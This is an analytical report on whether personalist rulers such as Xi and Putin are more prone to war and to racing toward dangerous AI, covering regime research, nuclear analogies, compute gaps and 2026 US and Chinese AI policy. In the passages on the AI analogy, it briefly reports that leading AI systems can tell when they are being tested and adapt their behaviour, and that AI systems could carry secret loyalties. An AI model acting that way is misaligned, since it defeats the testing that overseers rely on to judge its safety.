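In March 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, as Esarey and Han recount in *The Xi Jinping Effect*. *China in Xi's "New Era"* argued that year that Xi was taking the country back to personalist dictatorship after Mao's successors had tried for decades to prevent one. The change was partly symbolic, because the presidency is the least powerful of Xi's three main posts, and the other two, head of the party and head of the military commission, had no such limit.

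In 2022 Xi filled the other six seats on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, with loyalists. Stevens (2025), in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command*, concludes that the party line is now whatever Xi says it is. Fletcher Forum's *The Personalist Republic of China* adds that Xi has sidelined the premier and the cabinet, which traditionally served as counterweights.

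The military purge has gone furthest. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, the senior of the military commission's two vice chairs (Associated Press, *China's top general under investigation in latest military purge*, 2026). The official charges, listed by Marine Corps University, included undermining the system that gives Xi, the commission's chairman, final responsibility. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, a collection of essays by specialists, counts 101 senior officers who have lost their posts or gone missing since 2022. The purges have affected about 52 percent of the army's 176 leading positions. Only one of the six generals who joined the commission in 2022 remains, and he made his career in discipline and personnel.

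The party's rules still place some limits on Xi. Only the Central Committee, a body of about 200 full members, can choose a new military commission, so he has to convene it to fill the empty seats. A party congress is also due in 2027. These rules would restrain him if the members were willing to use them, but Xi reportedly vetted them himself. He also delayed a regular Central Committee meeting from 2023 to 2024 without visible trouble.

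Others focus on the party's interests rather than on Xi. Stanford REAP's *A World Safe for Autocracy* presents Jessica Chen Weiss's view that the party's wish to survive drives its foreign policy. She argues that the party pursues sovereignty, security and development, which makes it assertive over Taiwan but flexible on matters it considers peripheral. If she is right, a different leader would face much the same pressures. Stevens also treats the regime's survival as the overriding aim, but gives Xi's ideology far more weight in determining what survival requires.

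Xi's rise also doesn't fit well with research on how personalist rule begins. In an article for Good Authority, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argue that leaders usually gain personal power where the party or the security forces are weak, often by creating their own party, as they say Putin did. But Xi inherited one of the strongest ruling parties in the world.

### China's use of force since 2012

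Under Xi, China has used threats and limited force in three places without going to war, and its record differs between them.

China has clearly increased its pressure on Taiwan. It held very large exercises after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022. It has since held two large named exercises a year, and it set records for air and sea activity in 2025. But it has not fired on Taiwanese forces or tried to seize any of the small islands they hold.

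Chinese and Indian troops faced off near the Indian border at Doklam in 2017. In 2020 they fought in the Galwan valley, mostly with clubs and stones, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died. The two governments have since reduced tensions, but Suyash Desai finds in the CSIS collection that the number of Chinese exercises near the border has stayed roughly constant through the purges.

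From 2013, China built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, and it later rammed Philippine boats and fired water cannon at them. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer and a Chinese coastguard ship collided while chasing a Philippine vessel. But China had already become more aggressive under Hu Jintao, whose colleagues could check him. The China Story's *China's Foreign Policy Aggressiveness* describes an "aggressive turn" in 2010 and 2011, with further incidents at sea in early 2012.

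This record fits a moderate version of the theory. China starts more confrontations than it did in 2010, and most would count as militarized disputes. But part of the rise began before Xi, and his official defence budget is more than twice Hu's last one. A collective leadership with the same navy might have pushed its neighbours almost as hard. Xi has also stopped short of war, even where he claims territory and has a much stronger army than his opponent.

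The purges could make Xi more cautious for a time and more dangerous later. Bonny Lin, in the CSIS collection, shows that they probably disrupted operations. In 2024 China's forces began exercises within three or four days of Taiwanese behaviour Beijing disliked. In 2025 they took 19 days to begin in April and 12 in December, though politics may also have caused the delay. Thomas Christensen thinks Xi's evident distrust of his generals makes an invasion less likely for now, but he thinks a blockade would be much easier. He and Joel Wuthnow both worry that newly promoted officers, having seen what happened to Zhang, may hesitate to tell Xi that a war would go badly.

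### Forecasts and their results

Many forecasters failed to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Tuncdogan (2025), in *Why Many Underestimated Russia’s Invasion Risk*, collects predictions from the weeks before it and argues that analysts treated Putin as an ordinary leader who had to bargain with his elite. Andrei Kortunov, who headed a Russian foreign policy institute, saw no grounds to expect an invasion because he thought the gains would be very limited and, correctly, that the losses would be huge.

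The Strategy Bridge's *Fewer Checks, More Balancing*, GIS Reports' *Xi’s power consolidation and military calculus* and a 2024 essay in *Foreign Policy* all infer from Xi's personal power that war is more likely. The table also lists other forecasts, including one from the director of the CIA that Culverwell (2026) reports in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
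|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | The Strategy Bridge | Xi's consolidation raises the risk of a miscalculated war | No war, but too vague to score |
| Early 2022 | Kortunov and others | Russia will probably not invade Ukraine | Wrong |
| 18 February 2022 | President Joe Biden | Putin has decided to invade | Right |
| 2022 | Weeks and Colgan | Putin is unlikely to stop unless the costs become personal | Right so far |
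| January 2023 | US Air Force General Mike Minihan | The United States and China will fight in 2025 | Wrong |
| February 2024 | Foreign Policy | Personalist China is especially prone to costly wars | No war, but too vague to score |
| Early 2025 | Atlantic Council survey | China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years (65 percent of experts agreed) | Open until 2035 |
| 2026 | Lin | A large campaign against Taiwan would be very difficult in the near term | No campaign so far |
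| 2026 | GIS Reports | China is moving toward a higher likelihood of war | Too vague to score |
| November 2026 | Dixon and Beznosiuk | The current talks will not end the war in 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | Jomini of the West | Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of force (80 to 95 percent) | Open |
| December 2026 | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Putin will have to consider diplomacy if his winter offensive fails | Open |

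The Atlantic Council's 65 percent is the share of experts who agreed, not the probability of an attack. If those who agreed put the chance at 55 percent on average and the rest put it at 20 percent, the group's average would be about 43 percent over ten years. That is a yearly risk of roughly 5.5 percent, which would leave about an 89 percent chance of two years without an attack. The peace since the survey is therefore very weak evidence about whether the experts were right.

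Analysts who relied on personalism have done better on Russia than those who ignored it, but most of them wrote after the invasion of Ukraine. Biden correctly forecast the invasion using intelligence about Russian troops and plans, not a theory of regimes. Analysts have also issued several warnings about China based on personalism, but no war has occurred so far.

### What two countries can and can't settle

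Two rulers are too few to estimate an average. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of starting a war was 1.5 percent for a personalist ruler and 0.5 percent for a party regime. Over the 18 years from 2004 to 2022, the chance of at least one war would be about 24 percent at the first rate and 9 percent at the second, so Putin's war is about 2.8 times as likely at the higher rate. Xi's eight years of peace since 2018 are only about 1.1 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would end up about 72 percent confident in the higher one.

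Russia and China are weak tests of the theory. Putin attracts so much attention because he started a war, while few people test the theory on Nursultan Nazarbayev's peaceful Kazakhstan. Russia and China are also large nuclear powers with territorial claims, unlike most of the regimes in Weeks's data. PRIO's *Why Putin is Losing* classes Putin as a "boss", Weeks's term for a civilian personalist ruler, and Xi is a civilian too, so neither case is evidence about military rulers.

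Future events could test the theory better if researchers decide in advance which outcomes would count for or against it. In Russia, the theory would gain support if Putin kept fighting after a failed winter offensive and stayed secure in office, and a weaker successor soon made peace. It would lose support if he accepted a costly compromise while his control over the elite was as strong as ever. If insiders removed him after a defeat, that would count more heavily against the theory, because it would show that an unchecked ruler had more to fear from failure than Weeks assumes.

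Chinese caution over the next two or three years would be only weak evidence against the theory, since Xi has dismantled the command he would need to invade Taiwan. Restraint in the early 2030s would be much stronger evidence against it if Xi had by then rebuilt the army and had officers he trusted. An attack on Taiwan with poor odds of success, after Xi had overruled or removed the officers who objected, would be strong evidence for the theory. A limited blockade with good prospects would be weak evidence either way, because a ruling committee might order that too.

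## The case that the findings carry over to racing toward dangerous AI

No study has tested whether personalist rulers are more likely than other leaders to race toward dangerous AI. There are no finished races to study, so the argument that they would be relies on an analogy with wars and nuclear programmes.

Writers on AI have made parts of this case but apparently not the whole of it. Most of their work on races concerns competition between states. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss how rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) might affect international stability. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect leaders in general, not just autocrats, to demand AI that serves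 their own interests rather than humanity's. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how advanced AI could help one person seize power, but not how much risk that person would take to get the AI. This report combines these ideas with Weeks's theory of war, and the resulting argument should not be attributed to her.

### A leader's sum

*To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of an AI race, sets out the basic trade-off. Developers who follow safety procedures pay for them and advance at normal speed. Those who skip them save the money and advance faster, but risk a disaster. A leader who races therefore accepts more danger in return for a better chance of winning. He expects to gain if

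pG > qL + C

Here p is how much racing, rather than going carefully, raises the leader's chance of winning, and q is how much it raises the chance of catastrophe. Both are differences because a careful country can also win, and a rival's AI can also cause a catastrophe.

G, the private gain, is what victory would be worth to the leader himself in power abroad, safety at home or fame. Experts disagree about how much the winner would gain. Some think the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could dominate the world. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, who developed the theory of audience costs, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others think spies would soon erase any lead.

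L, the private loss, is what the leader would lose in a catastrophe, including his office if people at home could remove him for it. Harm to everyone else counts only if he cares about it or they can punish him for it. C is the political damage he suffers from racing even if no catastrophe follows. It includes fights over money, resignations by worried officials, and the risk that colleagues will remove him for spending a fortune and still coming second.

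Suppose a checked and an unchecked leader face the same odds. Racing would raise the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 10. Both value winning at 20 and count catastrophe as a loss of 40. The checked leader answers to a party leadership that dislikes the plan, so racing would also bring him a political loss of 4 at home. His expected gain is 0.3 × 20 = 6 and his expected loss is 0.1 × 40 + 4 = 8, so he proceeds carefully. The unchecked leader has filled the party leadership with his own men, so his political loss would be only 1. His expected loss is 0.1 × 40 + 1 = 5, which is less than the expected gain of 6, so he races.

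The highest extra risk of catastrophe a leader will accept is (pG − C) / L. That is 5 percent (2/40) for the checked leader and 12.5 percent (5/40) for the unchecked one.

Terms other than political cost could also differ. Each row of the table after the first changes one of the checked leader's numbers enough to make him race.

| Leader | p | G | q | L | C | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
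| Checked | 0.3 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | −2 |
| Nobody can block the programme | 0.3 | 20 | 0.1 | 40 | 1 | +1 |
| Wants victory more | 0.3 | 30 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | +1 |
| Would keep his office after a disaster | 0.3 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 4 | +1 |
| Does not hear about hazards | 0.3 | 20 | 0.025 (believed) | 40 | 4 | +1 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that some of these changes are more plausible than others. For the leader who would keep his office, L has to fall by three-quarters, which could happen only if losing office were most of the harm he would face from a disaster.

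### How each mechanism would apply to AI

A leader who rose through coups, rebellions or purges might want to win an AI race more than other leaders do, or overestimate his chance of winning it safely. The finding that former rebels are much more likely to pursue nuclear weapons suggests that a taste for risk can extend from fighting to a long technical project. But Weeks argues partly that such leaders trust force, and that trust gives them no particular reason to think an untested AI system is safe.

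In Weeks's account, unchecked rulers also start bad wars because nobody will remove them for losing. The equivalent in AI is a failure the country survives, such as an accident that shuts down the power grid or a programme that uses up the budget and produces nothing. Party colleagues could dismiss a leader for either, but not for a catastrophe that killed them all, so the fear of removal gives a checked leader no extra reason to guard against that outcome.

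The lack of a veto on spending carries over more directly to AI. Way and Weeks point out that North Korea spent about as large a share of its economy on nuclear weapons as the average country spent on its entire defence. A ruler who could impose such a burden on a poor country could also give an AI programme electricity, chips and engineers over his ministers' objections. This freedom matters less where private companies pay for AI. A veto also restrains a leader only if those who hold it see the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a politburo that did so might worry more about falling behind than about the danger.

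Nuclear weapons may deter a foreign army, but they can't help a ruler watch his officers or break up a protest, as AI could. Chemical and biological weapons are a closer precedent. Koblentz, whom Way and Weeks cite, argues that they can defend a leader against threats at home, with Saddam Hussein's Iraq as the main example. Forethought notes that even dictators now depend on other people to stay in power, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone. A ruler who has spent decades making his police forces spy on one another would value that loyalty highly. G could therefore be much larger for him than for an elected leader, who will leave office anyway.

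A ruler who wants AI to protect his hold on power wouldn't necessarily race to build it. Surveillance and censorship don't require the most capable AI, so he could get much of that protection from systems well behind the most advanced ones. Forethought also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A ruler who distrusts his generals has good reason to distrust a system that his engineers or a foreign government could have tampered with, and checking it takes time.

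Subordinates' fear of reporting hazards may be the most dangerous mechanism, because it affects even a ruler who doesn't want to gamble. Iraq's nuclear scientists hid delays from Saddam, which did little harm outside the programme. An AI team that hid warning signs could leave a ruler thinking the extra risk was 2.5 percent when it was 10 percent. Warning signs are also easy to explain away. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so a reassuring test result may be weak evidence of safety. Employees in democracies also have reasons to hide bad news, but reporting it usually puts their jobs at risk rather than their lives.

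### Why a nuclear programme is a closer match than a war

An AI race, like a nuclear programme, would take years of spending on scientists, power and equipment before anyone knew the result, whereas a war can begin within days of a ruler's order. Outsiders would struggle to measure the race's progress because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. AI engineers, like nuclear scientists, command no troops that could stage a coup.

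A ruler may also want advanced AI for the same reason he may want nuclear weapons, to protect himself. According to Way and Weeks, North Korea's ruler sped up his nuclear programme after seeing Saddam Hussein fall. This resembles racing more closely than starting a programme does, because he was already trying to build a weapon and chose to go faster.

Some analysts already use nuclear strategy as a model for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. A rival could then attack an unfinished AI programme, as Israel attacked Iraq's reactor in 1981. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, finds the nuclear analogy compelling if superintelligence turns out to be a "wonder weapon", but warns that the analogy may exaggerate how soon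 the effects would come.

If the analogy holds, the most relevant evidence is about who starts nuclear programmes, not how long they pursue them. Personalist regimes are estimated to have about 2.5 times the yearly risk of starting one, but the margin of error is wide and would remain so even if the analogy were perfect. Suppose a checked leader who is able to race has a 4 percent chance of deciding to do so each year, or 18 percent over five years. An unchecked leader's five-year chance would then be 41 percent under the central estimate, with a range of about 17 to 79 percent.

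Way and Weeks also widened their definition of nuclear pursuit to include countries that only explored the option, as Switzerland did in the 1950s and 1960s. The estimates for personalist regimes became a little smaller but remained significant. They also tested whether the effect of personalist rule on programme starts had changed over the decades, as attitudes to nuclear weapons changed, and found no sign that it had. This gives some mild support for applying the finding to a new technology, but with at most 17 starts the test could easily have missed a change.

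Personalist rulers have a poor record of finishing nuclear programmes, which suggests that a ruler who has wrecked his country's institutions may never build an AI system capable enough to be dangerous. But if he obtained one with foreign help or by theft, the same bad management would make an accident more likely.

A larger problem is that the nuclear data record who tried to build weapons, not how much safety they gave up for speed. The early programmes allow a rough comparison. From 1949, Stalin's plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, exposing tens of thousands of people downstream. In December of that year, the American plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium production, and did not tell the people living nearby. The Soviet plant did far more harm, as the theory would predict.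 But American officials, who served an elected government, also secretly exposed their own citizens because of a rival.

### What Putin and Xi have said and done about AI

In 2017, Vladimir Putin made the best-known remark by any ruler on this subject, telling students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world" (translation quoted in Afifi-Sabet 2026, *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*).

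By 2025 Putin was talking more about independence. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that on 19 November 2025, at a conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber, he called for a national task force on Russian AI models, which he described as vital to sovereignty. TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries* quotes him as saying that entire countries were competing to have their own models. He also said that growth in nuclear energy would let Russia expand its computing power for AI, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. On 10 April 2026 he announced a new body to develop and coordinate Russia's AI strategy, GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026) reports.

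At the next Sber conference, on 26 November 2026, Putin revised his famous remark. The business news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026), quotes him as saying that even the newest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He said a country that wants to lead must also reorganise its economy and management so that people and autonomous systems work well together. He may have changed his mind, but a ruler whose country is far behind also has a reason to play down the value of leading in AI. A week earlier, the newspaper Аргументы и Факты reported in *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he had claimed that Russia had a global advantage in AI.

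Putin's fears about AI are more relevant to the theory than his boasts. *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026), on the news site Infox.ru, reports his warning that nobody outside Russia must be able to press a button and make everything stop working, and that nobody must ever use AI against Russia. This resembles the wish for tools that protect the ruler, though he was speaking of the country's security, not his own. It also gives Russia a reason to build its own systems, but not necessarily to build them quickly or skip safety work.

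Putin has also spoken in favour of restraint. On 1 October 2026 he said the world needed to agree in good time on rules for using AI, according to the state broadcaster RT's *Путин* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the three had discussed threats from AI. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) highlights several topics from their joint declaration, including nuclear risk reduction but not AI.

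Xi has similarly combined ambition with caution. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, but also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

None of these statements or programmes shows that either man would accept a higher risk of catastrophe to win. Many governments fund AI models, plan power stations and set up committees. American leaders have used language at least as competitive. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme to reach artificial general intelligence first, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Personalist rulers don't look keener to race than elected ones,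 judging by public statements alone.

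## The case that a decision to race differs from a decision to start a war

Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War and ruled Iraq for another 12 years. A decision to race is different because no leader would survive an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. An unchecked ruler may lose little from a military defeat, but he would lose as much as a prime minister would from human extinction.

How much this matters depends on what share of the danger is extinction. Suppose racing has an expected gain of 2 for both a checked and an unchecked leader. As in the earlier war example, the checked leader loses 20 and the unchecked leader loses 5 if the country survives a failure. Either leader loses 100 if everyone dies. The table shows the highest extra risk of disaster each would accept, leaving out political losses from racing.

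| Share of disasters the country would survive | Checked leader | Unchecked leader |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| 50% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 2% |

The unchecked leader accepts four times as much risk as the constrained one if the country would survive every disaster, but the two barely differ if half of the disasters would kill everyone. The record of rulers who kept power after a defeat is therefore a fair guide to how such rulers might treat the risk of a blackout or a wasted budget, but a poor guide to how they would treat the risk of extinction.

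A ruler might also race because he fears the death, prison or exile that fallen dictators risk. Suppose he thinks that if he proceeds carefully, there is a 10 percent chance that a rival's AI will help bring him down and his enemies will kill him. Racing cuts that chance to 4 percent but adds a 5 percent chance of extinction. His total risk of death falls from 10 to 9 percent, so he races. For an elected leader who would retire after losing the race, racing would only add the 5 percent risk of death. This supports the view that dictators are more likely to race, but for nearly the opposite of Weeks's reason, since this ruler gambles because he is insecure.

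Age doesn't suggest that Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping would be more willing to race than Donald Trump. An older leader has fewer years of life to lose, and Trump, at 80, is older than both.

### Many small decisions

An invasion starts with an order, so a leader's colleagues know what they are objecting to if they dislike it. A race to build AI consists of thousands of smaller choices, such as buying chips, hiring engineers or ending a safety test two weeks early. A politburo that could refuse a war might never vote on any of these, so leaders who face such checks and leaders who don't should differ less over racing than over war. But a race also lasts for years, which gives colleagues more time to notice the danger and object than they would have before a surprise attack.

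Companies make many of the choices in an AI race. In late September 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company sometimes chose not to train a model at all. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports this alongside President Trump's promise the next day never to stifle the technology.

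Weeks's question about who can remove the leader may therefore apply to companies as well as governments. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Nobody has tested whether developers with a dominant founder take more risks than others, and the sample would be almost as small as the sample of countries.

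### Belief and nerve

Every ruler knows what a lost war looks like, and generals can study thousands of past battles, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether one is likely. A leader's decision to race may therefore depend much more on whether he believes in the danger than on how much danger he will tolerate.

In the earlier example, a checked leader would accept an extra risk of up to 5 percent and an unchecked leader up to 12.5 percent. Suppose leaders' estimates of this risk range from 0.1 to 50 percent, with the same share of leaders in each doubling (as many between 1 and 2 percent as between 10 and 20 percent). About 63 percent of leaders then put the risk below 5 percent and race with or without checks. About 22 percent put it above 12.5 percent and hold back either way. Checks change the decision only for the remaining 15 percent.

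This weakens the analogy if leaders' beliefs don't depend on the type of regime. They may depend on it, though, if fear keeps subordinates from warning an unchecked ruler.

The war research also covers military officers, who have no clear counterpart in AI. Weeks argues that officers' shared training makes them readier to use force. AI engineers and executives have no such training in common, and some want to go slower. Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, has been among the best-known advocates of a slowdown. We can therefore learn little about AI from the findings on juntas and strongmen. This weakens the analogy only slightly, since the better evidence about personal power comes from civilian regimes.

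A personalist ruler may also go slowly because he fears that advanced AI could weaken his own control.

### Who can race in late 2026

A ruler who wants to race may be far from able to, as the failed nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya show. In AI, the scarcest resource is computing power. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power one of China's largest AI data centres has. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then estimated how many chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, were running inside.

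Horinger has an estimated computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's directory entry *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

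Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, all of them together would equal about 690,000 H100s, still well short of the single site Colossus 2. That total leaves out Huawei's weaker chips and the foreign chips in China, some of which got there despite American export controls. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

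One reason is that AI chips need a special fast kind of memory, and Nvidia has far more of it than Huawei. In an Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply in 2028. It would then have about as much memory as Nvidia, but its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte.

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that they may fall up to nine months behind. Following evidently takes fewer resources than leading, partly because developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation that American companies are trying to stop. China can therefore build systems that may be dangerous, though it is much less able to build them first. A country that is behind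 also has a reason to spend less time on safety tests.

Foreign governments also influence how fast China can develop AI, whereas Saddam's neighbours had no comparable control over the size of his army. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the American think tank CFR, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would have given the country more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An American decision on exports could thus affect the speed of Chinese AI development more than any change in Xi's appetite for risk.

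Russia, the clearer case of personalist rule, is far behind the United States and China in AI. The Gulf monarchies have money but depend on American chips, and Weeks's four types don't cover monarchies. So in AI, as of late 2026, the theory applies mainly to Xi, whose country is second.

### What the United States has done

The leading developers are private companies in a democracy, and for most of Trump's second term his administration tried to remove obstacles in their way. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government worried about overregulation and opposed attempts by American states to regulate the most advanced AI.

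Policy changed in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards among senior officials who had spent months dismissing such risks. By early May the government had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp break with the approach of innovating quickly to beat China. In August the companies accepted a voluntary framework for government review, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

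On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several companies signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. He also described AI as a contest with China with no second place.

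Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By early December the force had given developers until the end of the month to hire their outside auditors.

Congress has passed none of the three main bills now before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Jay Obernolte announced the original version of the FRONTIER Act in July, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues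 regard as a formal version of what the administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one that deals directly with racing. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal agency limit how fast a model's capabilities or the resources that go into it may grow. In effect, the agency could ban AI research that runs without human involvement. But most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force, which is a long time at the current rate of progress.

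### What China has done

China's government has regulated AI for longer, but mostly for other reasons. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to make them follow the party's content rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment. These rules can delay a release, but they mainly protect the party from what a chatbot might tell people. According to a report covered in the state newspaper's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (China Daily, 2026) in September 2026, policy was moving from technological development alone toward practical use and comprehensive regulation.

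Xi has spoken publicly about the kind of risk that matters for racing. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. He also encouraged developers to share their technology openly and opposed "overstretching" national security in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). That objection is presumably aimed at American export controls. In the same speech, he asked how people can get along with thinking machines (*Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026).

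The two governments have taken one joint step, agreeing during Xi's visit to Washington in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026; Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel could help them manage an accident, but it doesn't oblige either side to slow down. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi repeated his call for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

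### Whether regime type explains any of this

Judging by these speeches, the elected president wants to race and the unchecked party leader wants to be careful. The theory predicts the reverse, but the speeches are weak evidence against it, because a country's position in the race also affects what it wants. A country in front has little to gain from limits, while a country behind gains if limits slow the leader or if others share their technology. Trump said as much in September when he explained why he didn't want to cooperate too much with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" If China took the lead, the two men might switch positions.

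The change in American policy is more informative because it lets us compare a country with itself. Between April and December 2026, the United States moved from resisting rules to reviewing models before release. It had the same president and constitution throughout, so regime type can't explain the change. Mythos probably explains at least part of it, which fits the view that belief in the danger matters more than willingness to take risks.

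A domestic audience also seems to have some influence. The September White House meeting was partly a response to Americans' fears about AI, and many voters oppose new data centres near their homes. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown, and expect tougher hearings once Democrats take control of Congress in January. A personalist ruler could ignore most of this pressure. But much of the local opposition concerns electricity bills and land, so it could push data centres elsewhere without making AI safer.

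We can't see whether anyone in China has argued with Xi about AI. His public caution could reflect his own view, his officials' view, or good diplomacy for a country that is behind in AI. A choice that gave up an advantage would be better evidence, such as delaying a leading Chinese model for safety reasons when it was ready to overtake its American rivals.

### Scores of small states and two large ones

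Weeks's estimates average over scores of countries, most of them minor powers. Uganda under Idi Amin and Paraguay under Alfredo Stroessner count as much as China does. Her main data cover 1946 to 1999, when the only major powers under personalist rule were Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China. Anyone who applies the average to Xi has to assume that personalist rule has similar effects in minor powers and in a country with more than a billion people and a large technology industry.

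The nuclear record of the major powers gives a reason to doubt that personalist rule makes a leading state more likely to race. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested a bomb by 1964. Three of them were democracies and two were under personalist rulers when they decided to build it. Regime type may influence which less powerful states try for a nuclear weapon, but every major power built one. If advanced AI looks just as valuable, both leading countries may race regardless of who governs them, and regime type could then explain only how much safety each gives up.

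Even a correct average would hardly help predict one leader's choice. In the within-pair estimate, bosses have 1.6 times the odds of starting a dispute that machines have. If that ratio applied exactly to AI, and a checked leader had a 40 percent chance of racing over the next five years, an unchecked one would have a 52 percent chance. Researchers would need to observe nearly 300 leaders of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, and they will have two or three.

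Those two or three won't be independent either. If the American government speeds up because the Chinese government did, that is one race, not two separate decisions. It would also be hard to record who started the race, since no single purchase of chips marks its start.

### Why a small difference could still matter

A supporter of the theory can reply that the possible harm is large enough to matter even if the evidence is weak. In the last example, unchecked power adds 12 percentage points to the chance that a leader races. If racing adds 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, unchecked power adds 0.6 points (0.12 × 0.05). With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 48 million deaths. No government would ignore a danger of that size just because the evidence for it wasn't statistically significant.

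One unchecked ruler could also start a race that nobody else wanted, if his rival would race only in response. Even a ruler who is behind can do this, as long as his rival believes that the ruler might catch up.

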